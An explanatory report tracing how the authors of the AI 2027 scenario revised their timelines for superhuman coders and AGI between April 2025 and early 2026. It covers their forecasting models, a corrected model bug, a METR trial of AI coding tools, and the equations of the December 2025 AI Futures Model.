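# How the authors of AI 2027 revised their AGI timelines

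## What the authors forecast in April 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that can do almost everything a human mind can, and an AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. A widely read example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, released it on 3 April 2025. The year in the title is a poor guide to what each author forecast at the time. The authors have since revised their forecasts in public several times, towards later dates through 2025 and back towards earlier ones through 2026.

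Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who published a set of predictions, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. He said in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that he, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the founder of the Center for AI Policy, worked on every part of the scenario, and that he specialised in the timelines towards the end. Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the drafts in a livelier style.

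*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In the ending where the company keeps racing, AI surpasses OpenBrain's best coders in March 2027 and matches its best researchers at all AI research in August. AI becomes vastly better than any human researcher in November and reaches superintelligence in December.

### Milestones and units

The April forecast was mainly about the first of those events, the arrival of a *superhuman coder* (SC). *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement by Lifland and the researcher Nikola Jurkovic (2025), sets two requirements for an SC. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 1,000 research engineers could therefore run 30,000 agents, each taking one hour to do a job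 that takes the company's best engineer 30 hours.

The definition covers building experiments but not choosing them. A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) does both, so it also needs research taste, the skill of judging which experiments are worth running. In December 2025 the authors replaced SC with a different coding milestone, the *Automated Coder* (AC). The AI Futures Project describes it as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company that would give up all 1,000 of its programmers to keep its coding agents has reached AC, even if the agents are far less than 30 times as fast as a person.

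The authors use the term *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) for AGI, meaning an AI that equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. An AI that ran a whole research laboratory but argued court cases only as well as an average lawyer would be an SAR and not a TED-AI. *Superintelligence* (ASI) is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

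The forecasts use three units of measurement. The first is the *time horizon*, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced to measure how long a task an AI can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it, regardless of how long the AI takes. In early 2025 Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded at about 80% of tasks that take a skilled human 15 minutes. The horizon at a 50% success rate is roughly five times as long, so a time horizon means little without its success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic also require the AI to do the task at least as quickly and cheaply as the human.

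*Uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. If a programmer with AI tools finishes two days' work in one, the uplift in coding is 2. Research as a whole speeds up less, because experiments still have to wait for computers. In the scenario, a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up thirtyfold, makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only about four times as fast.

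*Effective compute* combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the methods and data. If a company uses ten times as much computing power, with methods that get three times as much out of it, its effective compute rises thirtyfold. Lifland prefers to measure AI progress against effective compute rather than time, because investment and hiring can speed up or slow down.

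### The scenario's date, the mode, the median and the model

The date when the authors expected AGI could mean four different things. The scenario's date is when an event happens in the story. The modal year is the one a forecaster thinks most likely. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived. The fourth is a model's output, which has its own mode and median and which the forecaster may not fully believe.

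An invented forecast shows how far the mode and the median can lie apart:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 18% | 28% |
| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 10% | 52% |
| Later, with less than 10% in any one year | 48% | |

The mode is 2027 and the median falls in 2029. Someone with this forecast can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 72% chance that the milestone won't be reached by the end of that year. The long tail of later years makes the median later without changing the mode. Moving only five percentage points from 2027 to the mid-2030s would shift the mode to 2028 and the median to 2030.

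*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pointed to the forecasts for transformative AI on the platforms Metaculus and Manifold at the time. Both peaked in 2027 or at the very end of that year, though their medians were in 2031.

A model's headline forecast can be the median of thousands of simulation runs, each with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, or the result of a single run with every input at its median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* notes that the two sometimes differ significantly. It reserves the term *all-things-considered* for a forecaster's own view, after adjusting for whatever the model leaves out.

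### Two models and their results

Lifland and Jurkovic published two models to forecast when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive, both of which later needed correction. In both, they assumed there would be no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply chain disruption.

The simpler method, *time-horizon extension*, starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder (SC). Lifland's central guess was that SC would require an 80% horizon of ten working years on tasks like METR's, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings, and he put the doubling time at four and a half months. The sixteenth doubling would come in 2031 if the pace stayed constant, or in 2028 if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

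So the answer depends heavily on whether doublings get faster, and there was little evidence about that. METR had found a doubling time of seven months over 2019 to 2025 and of three and a half months from 2024 on, but the recent figure came from few data points. The other argument for faster doublings was an analogy with people, since someone who can carry out a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month project. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant pace, 45% to accelerating doublings and 10% to slowing ones. The simulation then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, subtracts about one month because companies have better models than the ones they release, and includes the effect of AI speeding up AI research along the way.

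The second model, *benchmarks and gaps*, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems on which METR has compared AI agents with human experts. It first estimates when AI will saturate the benchmark, which means scoring about as well as the best human would in eight hours. An extrapolation of past scores put this in 2026. The model then lists what such an AI would still lack in a real company and estimates how many months each gap would take to close at the pace of progress in 2024. Lifland allowed 18 months for longer tasks, three for large codebases and six for working without tests that check the result. He added smaller amounts for handling several projects, specialised skills, cost and speed, and unknown gaps, which brought the sum of his central estimates to about 42 months. The simulation shortens that time as AI begins to help with the research.

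Lifland and Jurkovic also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch for estimates. The table gives each party's median year for SC, with 80% intervals for the all-things-considered views.

| Forecast of SC, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

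Lifland's two models gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028, and their modal years were 2026 and 2027. He placed significantly more weight on the second model because it accounts for each gap between benchmarks and real work separately. One 80% interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, which is wide enough to be compatible with almost any course of events in the next few years.

Most of the disagreement in the second row comes from judgement about the gaps. FutureSearch's central estimates add up to about 75 months, compared with Lifland's 42. The forecasters differed most on work without automatic feedback, a question on which nobody had good data in April 2025. Jurkovic allowed three months for it, Lifland six and FutureSearch eighteen.

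### What each author expected

Lifland's own SC median was 2030, two to three years later than his models gave, because the models might rest on a poor framework or miss something, and because other ways of estimating gave later dates. He then added one year to get a median of 2031 for AGI. FutureSearch made a similar correction of about a year. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives its reasons: governments might intervene, a war or a lawsuit might hold companies back, and the companies might not make superhuman coding their top priority.

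Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, so he expected AI to be able to do all cognitive work two years before Lifland expected it to be able to do all coding. Only ranges are on record for Larsen, Dean and Alexander. The scenario's explanatory notes put the authors' medians for SC between 2028 and 2030 and their modal years in 2027 or 2028. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that he and other members of the team had medians for the intelligence explosion in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is about a one in five chance that events go at least that fast.

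On these figures, the scenario's SC date of March 2027 was already earlier than every author's median at publication.

### The revision of February 2025

Kokotajlo's AGI median had been 2027 since late 2022, and he first revised it two months before the scenario appeared. Lifland told AXRP that when they began writing in 2024, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, where it has to notice its own mistakes and change its approach. Kokotajlo thought companies had not yet trained AI on such tasks at scale, and that a few more orders of magnitude of that training might be enough. He also expected AI to reach top scores on every benchmark he knew of by the end of 2027 if the current trend continued.

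In February 2025 he moved his median to 2028. The main reason he gave was the "benchmarks+gaps argument" that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing, which underlies the second of their two models. It holds that even if AI saturates every existing test by 2026, it will still need time to learn to handle large codebases, vague instructions and work that nobody can score automatically. Extrapolating benchmarks leaves that time out. If closing those gaps takes a few years, and going from automated engineering to AGI takes up to another year, 2027 would be early for AGI.

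He added that he probably found the argument convincing because "events like the pretraining slowdown" had shaped his intuitions. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For some years, larger pretraining runs had brought large gains. After GPT-4 in 2023, the growth in spending on training slowed, and people asked whether scaling had stopped producing such gains. Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up*, written just after the release of Grok 3, the first model of the next generation, instead argued that spending comes in bursts. It predicted that the coming scale-up would bring a jump at least as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

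Critics of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument thought it still underestimated how far AI had to go. Companies work towards whatever they can measure, so benchmark scores rise faster than unmeasured abilities, which make up much of the gaps. Past progress on benchmarks is therefore a biased guide to how quickly AI will close the gaps. Lifland partly agreed in the supplement, writing that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work had been smaller than he would have expected. His interval for the feedback gap, from under one month to 45 months, reflects that doubt, though his central estimate of six months gives it little weight.

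The same research moved Lifland's forecast in the opposite direction. His AGI median was 2035 in mid-2024. He lowered it to 2032 in December, when early versions of the timelines model gave shorter timelines than he had expected and AI scored higher on RE-Bench than he would have guessed. By April, his median was 2031. The gap between the two forecasters' medians had narrowed from eight years to three, which suggests that the team was not simply pushing its dates back.

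### Why the story stayed in 2027

When Kokotajlo changed his median, the authors had been working on the scenario for about a year. Its timeline had matched his median when they started writing. Lifland told AXRP that moving it to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Each period of the story builds on the one before, and the authors had already written a full draft, scrapped it and started again. Alexander wrote in the launch post that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and "would be annoying to change".

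The first reason fits how they wrote the scenario. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that at each point they wrote what they thought was most likely to happen next. A scenario written this way tends towards the mode, because it leaves out delays that are each improbable, such as an invasion of Taiwan, but that together help make the median later.

The quantitative forecasts had limited influence on the plot. Dean's compute figures came early and went into the story more or less directly. The takeoff forecast, which covers the time from automated coding to superintelligence, helped set the time between milestones. Otherwise, Lifland said, the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly served to explain the authors' reasoning. The 2027 in the title was therefore Kokotajlo's median from early 2024 rather than the output of a model. By April 2025, it had become his mode, the year he considered most likely.

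The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* disclosed the difference on publication, though not prominently. It stated in its first footnote that the team's median for AGI was "somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts" and that the story showed something like their mode. Alexander made the point in the subtitle of his post, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

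## Mid-2025: a corrected model and slower evidence

Within five months of publishing the scenario, both lead forecasters had moved their AGI medians later. Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, and Kokotajlo moved his from 2028 to the end of 2029 in August. In the AI Futures Project's history of their forecasts, Lifland attributes his change to "corrections to our timelines model and downlift". Downlift is AI assistance that slows work down. Kokotajlo cited a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who had just lowered his estimate of the chance of very fast progress.

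### Corrections to the timelines model

The authors had offered to pay for criticism of their model. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, says that two readers, Peter Johnson and titotal, earned $500 each. Titotal, a physicist who writes under that name on internet forums, had published a long critique in June.

Lifland acted on Johnson's suggestions first, updating both models in an appendix to Lifland and Jurkovic dated 7 May. The largest change accounted better for diminishing returns to research, a problem the authors returned to later in the year, and added 13 months to the time-horizon model's median. The April version had fixed at the start of each simulation run whether doublings would speed up. In the May version, the chance of a speed-up starts lower and rises as the time horizon gets longer, which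 added five months. With some smaller changes, the median moved by 18 months in the time-horizon model and by 15 months in benchmarks and gaps, to March 2030.

The error that titotal found was in how the model calculated AI's speedup of AI research. The model multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by a factor that starts at about 1.1, meaning that progress is 10% faster than it would be without AI's help. Lifland's central estimate for the factor at SC was 8.5, and the code had to fill in the values between. Lifland meant the part above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to SC, that part would be the geometric mean of those two numbers, about 0.87, which makes the factor 1.87. The code instead took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Algorithmic progress in the middle of the simulation therefore ran at about three times its normal pace instead of less than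 twice, and SC arrived too soon.

Running the calculation backwards revealed the error. For earlier years the factor fell below 1, which would mean that researchers made slower progress with the AI tools of the time than they would have made without AI. The authors said that the bug was fairly simple, that someone should have caught it, and that Lifland took responsibility.

| Time-horizon model, Lifland's inputs | Median for SC | Shift |
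|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | |
| May 2025 update | February 2029 | 18 months |
| Speedup error also fixed | November 2029 | 9 months |

In this model, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The error titotal found accounts for a third of the 27-month shift, and most of the rest is due to Johnson.

The authors first replied to titotal in a forum comment, saying the criticisms weren't strong enough to move their overall median significantly. They later edited the comment to say that such a shift was plausible. In their full reply, they conceded that they should have checked the model against past data, that one of their arguments for accelerating doublings was flawed, and that they had joined the parts of the benchmarks-and-gaps model badly. They dropped the RE-Bench part from their next model. They also admitted that a graph they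 had circulated, showing time horizons on the way to 2027, did not come from the model and had its own bug.

Their most important disagreement with titotal was over the 45% probability they had given to accelerating doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029 whether it begins at 15 minutes or a fraction of a second, which titotal thought made no sense. The authors answered that a curve starting at a shorter horizon should also start with a longer doubling time. They added that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must speed up at some point if anyone is to build one.

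That argument does not establish when the speed-up begins. Lifland guessed that it would become substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months, but his curve began accelerating at 15 minutes. He acknowledged that the curve was probably too aggressive at short horizons. Even so, the authors concluded that they should have given acceleration a probability above 45%, which alone would have made the forecast earlier.

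It isn't obvious how far all this should have moved Lifland's median. His April median of 2030 for SC already included an allowance for undiscovered mistakes, and the corrected models now gave almost exactly that date, late 2029 and early 2030. He could have kept his forecast and said that the allowance had already covered the corrections. He instead added two years to his AGI median, which in effect kept some allowance for mistakes not yet found.

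### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

The starting value of 1.1 came from Jurkovic's guess that chatbots and coding assistants were making algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. In July 2025, METR published evidence that AI might not be speeding up some skilled programmers at all.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They paid the developers $150 an hour and asked each to list real tasks their project needed. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, the developer first estimated how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, developers could use any tool they liked,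 or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers defined every task before the toss, so nobody could make AI look productive by splitting the same work into more pieces.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists a 38% cut.

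The developers' mistaken belief may matter as much to a forecaster as the slowdown. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies rest largely on users' impressions, and these developers had misjudged even the direction of the effect. A lower starting speedup also delays everything that follows in the model, because the speedup grows in proportion to its size. If AI sped up algorithmic progress by only 2% at the start instead of 10%, the speedup factor halfway to SC would be about 1.4 instead of 1.87.

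The trial is weaker evidence about AI companies than about the projects it covered. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, and could not tell for the other ten. Many of the contributing features were particular to the setting, such as developers' deep knowledge of their own code. A researcher who writes a new experiment from scratch does rather different work from a developer who maintains a million lines of old code to a high standard. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, though nearly all had used chatbots. Becker and colleagues cautioned that their results did not rule out that AI helped in other settings or that later models would speed up the same developers.

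Lifland published no separate figure for the effect of downlift. His AGI median moved by 24 months and the time-horizon model's SC median by 27, so the corrections could account for his whole revision if he applied them in full. If he applied them only in part, because his April forecast had already allowed for errors, the trial accounted for more of the change. When METR announced the trial's result, Kokotajlo wrote that it had lengthened his timelines somewhat.

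Better tools could undermine any conclusion that relied on the slowdown itself. METR (2026) gave a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the original slowdown. Its raw results with later tools pointed to a speedup, and probably understated it because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### Greenblatt's reassessment after GPT-5

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 prompted Greenblatt to review the year in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He told a reader on the Redwood Research blog (2025) that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5".

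At the start of 2025, Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for a burst of progress. Companies were scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and he could imagine the 50% time horizon reaching eight hours by August. Progress was quick, but there was no very large jump. The time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Even that acceleration might have been a one-off gain from OpenAI's o3 model, with progress close to the old rate since. He also suspected that GPT-5 was not built on a much better pretrained model, which suggested that OpenAI now expected little from larger pretraining runs. The pretraining slowdown had already influenced Kokotajlo in February.

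Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes. Getting from there to tasks that take a person a month requires between eight and nine doublings, or about four years at that pace. He thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially around that point.

He based his estimate for the start of 2029 on how much would have to happen before then. He gave a 25% chance that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, since the length of tasks it could do would have to double every 96 days on average. He expected that fully automating research engineering would then take longer still, probably well over a year. Automating the rest of AI research and development might take another three to eighteen months. All of this could happen by the start of 2029 only if AI reached month-long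 tasks early and the later steps were short.

He therefore cut his probability of fully automated AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell less, from 50% to 45%. He saw another year of steady growth as a reason to raise the 2033 figure, because it made the trend less likely to flatten soon. But he had also ruled out some scenarios in which progress was unusually fast, and he thought this mattered more.

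GPT-5 was compatible with more than one view of the trend. Counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, the rise in the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to 26 implies a doubling time of about seven months, the long-run rate. The forecasting model's simulations, however, start in April. The AI Futures Project calculated a doubling time of about four months from that date, which matched the faster recent trend, but it miscounted the time between 1 April and 7 August as 3.2 months. The correct interval, 4.2 months, gives a doubling time of a little over five months. By early December the authors had raised their median doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6, close to Greenblatt's 170 days. At a constant pace, that increase adds between 16 months and two years over the 16 doublings that Lifland thought SC required.

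Kokotajlo wrote that he "directionally" agreed with Greenblatt and that his own numbers were somewhat different, but the gap was several years. Greenblatt's median for automating AI research was later than the start of 2033, while Kokotajlo's median for AGI, a harder milestone, was the end of 2029.

In a footnote, Greenblatt traced the difference to two main disagreements. Kokotajlo saw a 35% chance of doublings speeding up enough to average half the expected 170 days until AI could do month-long tasks. Greenblatt put the chance at 10% or 15%, because a constant pace still fitted the data well and because he thought people's general skills come into play only on tasks of a few months. They also disagreed about the size of the gap between month-long benchmark tasks and automated research engineering, which Greenblatt thought would take about two years to cross. In June, titotal had raised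 the same dispute over accelerating doublings, and the summer's data had not settled it.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as attributing his later date to "improved timelines models & slightly slower than expected progress in general". By that account, the model corrections influenced him as well as Lifland, and slower progress was a modest part of his reasoning.

### FutureSearch's review

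The FutureSearch forecasters had less to revise because their April medians for SC were already in 2032 and 2033. In *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025), they wrote that they had predicted superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters thought. Their January 2032 date from the benchmarks-and-gaps model was roughly three times as far away as Jurkovic's, but less than twice as far away as Lifland's.

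The review tested one of their reasons for expecting delay, that companies might prefer commercial success to a race for AGI. The scenario depends on at least one leading company devoting most of its resources to AI for internal use. FutureSearch found a heavy focus on speeding up research only at Anthropic, whose staff used its coding agent, Claude Code, extensively. OpenAI had moved strongly towards consumer products, including its video app Sora and shopping features, though it had also built the coding agent Codex. Google DeepMind had changed little, and xAI was working on companion chatbots and on Grok for the social network X.

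This is weak evidence for a later date. The scenario needs only one company, and Anthropic was a candidate, although FutureSearch thought its safety policy made it unlikely to drive an unchecked takeoff. Consumer products can also pay for the computing power that research needs, so a company that launches a shopping feature may still be trying to automate its own work.

Jurkovic's forecast also moved later during 2025, from three years until superhuman coders to four. FutureSearch said he, Kokotajlo and Lifland had drifted towards its position over the year. Their dates did move closer to FutureSearch's, but FutureSearch had argued from research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention, while Lifland and Kokotajlo were responding mainly to faults in a model, a trial of coding tools and the pace of technical progress.

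## How the December 2025 model works

On 31 December 2025, the authors replaced both of their April models with a single new one, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It uses the same equations throughout to cover the path from the AI of the time to superintelligence. Milestones divide this path into three stages. Stage 1 ends with the Automated Coder (AC), stage 2 with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and stage 3 with superintelligence.

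The model has 33 inputs, and Lifland and Kokotajlo each ran it with their own values. Lifland's values gave a median of late 2030 for AC, before he adjusted for what the model leaves out, and Kokotajlo's gave 2029.

The simulation uses a more exact definition of AC than a company's willingness to lay off every programmer. An AI is an AC if, placed in the company as it was in December 2025 and given 5% of the company's computing power, it would get as much coding done as all the human coders there would without AI.

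### Stage 1: the effective compute that automated coding requires

The model starts from METR's graph of time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each AI is fitted with an S-shaped curve that relates its chance of completing a task to the time a human expert needs. The AI's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The authors extend the trend in time horizons against effective compute instead of dates. They estimate how much effective compute was needed for past growth in horizons and continue that relation up to the horizon they think AC requires. This gives them an amount of effective compute, and the simulation calculates when the leading company will have it. The model uses time horizons only to estimate this amount.

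Relating the time horizon to effective compute lets the model account for a slowdown in inputs. Lifland told AXRP that companies could not keep increasing their computing power and research staff at the current pace into the 2030s. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and the time horizon doubles twice a year. Each doubling then requires half an order of magnitude more effective compute. If growth slows to tenfold every two years, a doubling requires the same increase but takes a year instead of six months.

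In the model, each doubling of the time horizon can require less effective compute than the one before. The *doubling difficulty growth factor* controls this. At a value of 1, every doubling requires the same amount and growth is exponential. At 0.9, each requires 10% less than the last. Lifland gives about 90% probability to values below 1, but the total requirement depends heavily on how far below. His median requirement for AC is an 80% horizon of 125 working years, about 19 doublings from GPT-5's 26 minutes. At a factor of 0.99, those 19 doublings require about as much as 17 doublings of the original size. At 0.9, they require less than nine.

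The last adjustment accounts for AI that already does part of the research. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The authors fix one point on the curve using their estimate that AI helped coders in late 2025 about as much as having 1.8 times as many software engineers. The other fixed point is AC, where the share must be 100%. An S-shaped curve never reaches its ceiling, so they set the ceiling at 105%, which lets the curve pass 100% at a definite level of effective compute.

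### Stage 2: from coding labour to research progress

The equations for research progress apply from the start of the simulation, but they matter most once AI has automated coding. They begin with the individual coding task. The labour that goes into task i, written Gᵢ, is the work of the people on it plus the work of any AIs that can do it. Total coding labour, L, combines all the tasks:

L = (average of Gᵢ^−2 over all tasks)^(−1/2)

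The exponent of −2 means that extra labour on one task makes up for very little of a shortage on another. Suppose a company's coders supply one unit of labour on every task, and AI then takes over half the tasks and supplies ten units on each. The coders move to the other half and supply two units on each of those, so L rises from 1 to about 2.8. Even if AI supplied unlimited labour on its half, L would still be about 2.8, because the coders' labour on the other half would limit it.

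The next equation combines coding with the computing power that experiments use:

X = [α × A^ρ + (1 − α) × B^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X is experiment throughput, roughly the number of experiments the company completes in a given time. A stands for experiment compute, raised to the power 0.65, and B for coding labour, raised to the power 0.5. Both powers reflect diminishing returns, so a hundred times as many coders increase the coding term only tenfold. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. ρ describes how well compute and coding can replace each other, and the authors' median for it is about −0.155.

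Because ρ is negative, throughput has a ceiling if coding labour grows without limit while compute stays the same. Lifland recalled on AXRP that, in the model, unlimited coding labour would speed up research about 15-fold. The 90% interval runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold.

Throughput alone is not progress, since a company can run many useless experiments. The model multiplies X by research taste, T, to get research effort, R:

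R = T × X

In the model, the median human researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, which means getting 3.7 times as much out of the same computing power. AI's taste rises along this scale as effective compute grows. AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, and T is the average taste of all remaining researchers, human or AI. T therefore rises slowly while AI is replacing the weakest researchers and faster once AI is better than most of them. With Kokotajlo's values, AI matches the company's median researcher in May 2030, around the time it makes coding ten times as fast. Stage 2 ends when AI matches the company's best researcher.

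Research effort then improves software efficiency, S, which measures how much AI capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × R

The left side is the rate at which efficiency improves. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When β is positive, constant research effort yields a smaller percentage gain each year, whereas if β were 0, efficiency would grow exponentially. The equation implies that S^β grows in proportion to the company's cumulative research effort. In the authors' median case β is about 0.315, so doubling the cumulative research raises efficiency about ninefold. The next ninefold gain takes twice as much additional research.

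The final equation closes the loop:

E = C × S

Effective compute (E) is training compute (C) times software efficiency. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, do each one more efficiently and choose better experiments. All three raise research effort, which makes software efficiency grow faster.

### Stage 3: when takeoff speeds itself up

Once AI does all the research, its progress may or may not accelerate without more computing power. Better research taste speeds up research, but each further improvement requires more research than the last. Which effect is stronger depends on β and a second number, m, the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of software efficiency. If m is greater than β, each doubling of research taste takes less time than the one before, which the authors call a *taste-only singularity*. In their median case, m is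 about 0.248, which is less than β. Each doubling of taste then requires about 2.4 times as much research as the last, but the company does research only twice as fast, so the doubling takes 20% longer. In 38% of the simulations, m is high enough for the doublings to get faster.

The other 62% can still reach superintelligence, because the company keeps adding computing power. Getting there from an SAR takes from months to many years, depending on the inputs. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines, because few people had studied takeoff.

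The equations describe AI research and don't directly model fields such as law or medicine. The authors date TED-AI by estimating when AI could automate 95% of American remote-work jobs, given three months of preparation and the resources of a large technology company. The AI Futures Project calls the way it converts research ability into this general ability very rough. Abilities can differ widely between fields, even within computer work. Thomas Kwa wrote for METR (2026) that AI's time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks.

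### Random draws and the basis for the inputs

The model is run many times with randomly drawn inputs, and its probability that AC arrives by a given date is the share of runs in which it does. Some of the inputs are correlated. In runs where AI learns to code quickly, its research taste is also more likely to improve quickly, so early dates tend to come with fast takeoffs. Kokotajlo doubted this link because he thought that if AGI came late, companies would have accumulated so much computing power that takeoff might be extremely fast.

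The results have a long tail of late dates. In runs where AC has not arrived by the early 2030s, slower growth in computing power and staff delays it further, and Lifland's 90th percentile was 2062. Because of this tail, the gap between the median dates for two milestones can differ from the median time between them. Lifland told AXRP that his medians for AC and TED-AI were three years apart, although his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years.

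The inputs that matter most rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Recent doubling time of the time horizon | METR's measurements |
| How fast ideas get harder to find (β) | Fit to the history of AI progress since the early or mid-2010s |
| Difference in taste between the best and the median researcher | Mostly surveys |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | How fast AI has moved through the human range in other fields |
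| Time horizon that AC requires | Judgement |
| Whether doublings get easier, and by how much | Judgement, with some weight on fitting past data |

Even the inputs based on data rely partly on assumptions. Nobody had measured AI's research taste over a long period, so the authors assumed that it would go from median to expert level about as fast as AI had on other measures. The model also assumes that its formula for taste holds for AIs whose taste far exceeds any human researcher's. The authors checked the formula's shape within the human range, using a survey with 12 respondents.

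Lifland told AXRP that he set the doubling difficulty growth factor by asking himself how hard it would be to go from one task length to another, for instance from 100 years to 500 compared with one minute to five. He answered without looking at what factor his answers implied, then chose the value that matched them best. This kept him from picking a factor to suit a date he already had in mind, but the input still rested on one person's intuition about tasks that no AI had attempted.

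### Doubts about the time-horizon anchor

The December 2025 model uses METR's trend because its authors thought the trend was the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. But Kokotajlo wrote that he was "quite nervous about relying so much on" it. He did not know whether a company could automate its coding with AI that had an 80% horizon of one month, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years.

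METR's Kwa doubted that horizons of months or years had a clear meaning. The tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works alone for three years. METR had no tasks with that kind of interaction, so it could not distinguish the two from its measurements. Reliability is another difficulty, because for some work automation is worthwhile only at success rates of 98% or more. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, while the original study had about 170 tasks in total.

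The shape of the trend determines how much the required horizon matters. The following dates come from a simple calculation that leaves out the rest of the model. It starts from GPT-5's 26-minute horizon in August 2025 and assumes the first doubling takes five and a half months.

| 80% horizon required | Date if the pace is constant | Date if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Mid-2029 | Spring 2028 |
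| 100 years | Early 2034 | Mid-2029 |

Choosing 100 years instead of one month delays the forecast by almost five years if the doublings come at a constant pace, but by just over a year if they get faster.

The main argument for faster doublings is still that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* adds that human ability hardly seems to depend on length. Teenagers write stories longer than any Shakespeare play, and being able to write a longer book does not in itself make someone a better writer. If AI becomes more like people in this respect, its success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer. Lifland told AXRP that he expected METR's fitted curves to flatten in this way eventually, but that this did not seem to be happening yet. The argument therefore supports eventual acceleration,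 but there was little evidence that it had begun.

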